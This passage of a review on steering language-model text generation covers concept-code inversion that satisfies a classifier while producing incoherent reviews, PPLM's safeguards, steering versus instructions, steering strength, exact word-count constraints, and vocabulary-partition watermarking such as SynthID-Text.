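The search succeeded by its own measure, because the classifier detected the right attributes in the code. The statistics also showed no problems at any point in training, so the failure became apparent only when the output was examined. Accuracy, as measured by separate classifiers on the generated reviews, was between 41 and 47 per cent on four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, close to the chance level of 42.5 per cent. Many texts repeated themselves or had nothing to do with restaurants.

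This happens because the objective rewards a higher classifier score even when no real review has a code like the one that produces it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that real positive reviews score about 2, a probability of 88 per cent. Moving the code until the score reaches 6 raises the probability to 99.8 per cent, so the search keeps going. The measurements show the same effect. In units of the training codes' spread, codes from real reviews lay about 1.0 from the average, while inverted codes lay 3.3 to 3.7 away. The injector had not been trained on codes like these, and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the changes it made with them were on average 40 times as large as with a real review's code.

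Bing and Shao then added a penalty for moving away from the training codes. Accuracy on combinations seen in training rose to about 57 per cent on the smallest GPT-2 and 53 per cent on Llama 3.2. A small network that predicts the average code for each set of labels was much simpler and more accurate, reaching 68 per cent on GPT-2 and 82 per cent on Llama.

PPLM also follows a classifier's gradients through a model's internal state, and it fails in a similar way when the steps are too large, as the repetitive texts about "The potato" showed. But its search starts from the state produced by real text and takes only a few small steps. It also uses a KL penalty and blends its output distribution with the unmodified one, two safeguards that bare inversion lacks.

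Bing and Shao did not run PPLM, and they limit their claim to models controlled through a concept code, so their result does not show that PPLM's gradients are ineffective. They suggest that the safeguards in methods such as PPLM help prevent the failure they found. The result is therefore a reason to keep those safeguards and to judge the finished text with an independent classifier.

### Where an instruction may not be enough

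Base models are the most obvious case for steering, because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. In the tests by Ashok and Póczos, FUDGE clearly helped the base Mistral avoid toxicity, but the instruction-trained version did better with just a one-sentence instruction. Steering a base model makes most sense when no instruction-trained version exists or when the user needs the base model's style. Even a base model can respond to a phrase that labels the text, as GPT-2 did for sentiment in 2022.

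Another advantage of steering is that its strength is adjustable. A user can set α or ω to any value, but can adjust an instruction only with words such as "slightly" or "very". Shin and colleagues found that increasing the strength of weighted decoding raised attribute accuracy but eventually made the grammar worse.

Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths for each steering vector in AxBench. At the later layers, stronger steering generally brought more of the concept into the text. At the earlier layers, the effect rose and then fell. Every increase in strength made the model worse at answering the request. Neither group compared adjusting the steering strength with giving graded instructions, so it is unclear how much finer the control from steering is in practice.

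The evidence is weaker for attributes that are hard to put into words. A classifier, helper model or prefix can learn a category from examples, even if nobody can define it well. The results on dialogue acts and news topics fit this argument, because the trained systems did much better than a model given only a category's name. But an instruction could have included definitions of those categories. A stronger test would use a category that people can recognise but struggle to describe, such as one writer's style.

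Exact counts of words and verbs are difficult for both approaches. In Ashok and Póczos's tests, the instruction-trained Mistral met a requirement of exactly five words 12 per cent of the time, and NeuroLogic met it 3 per cent of the time. Neither produced a text with exactly two verbs. For exactly two sentences, Mistral succeeded 92 per cent of the time and NeuroLogic 100 per cent.

Text watermarking changes a model's next-token probabilities directly to do something an instruction could hardly achieve. As Camargo describes it, one scheme uses a pseudorandom rule to divide the vocabulary into preferred and other tokens, then makes the preferred ones slightly more likely. This produces a statistical pattern across many tokens and is meant to leave the quality of the text intact. Google's SynthID-Text extended the idea towards large-scale use. Like GeDi, watermarking works by changing next-token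 probabilities, though it does not steer tone or topic.
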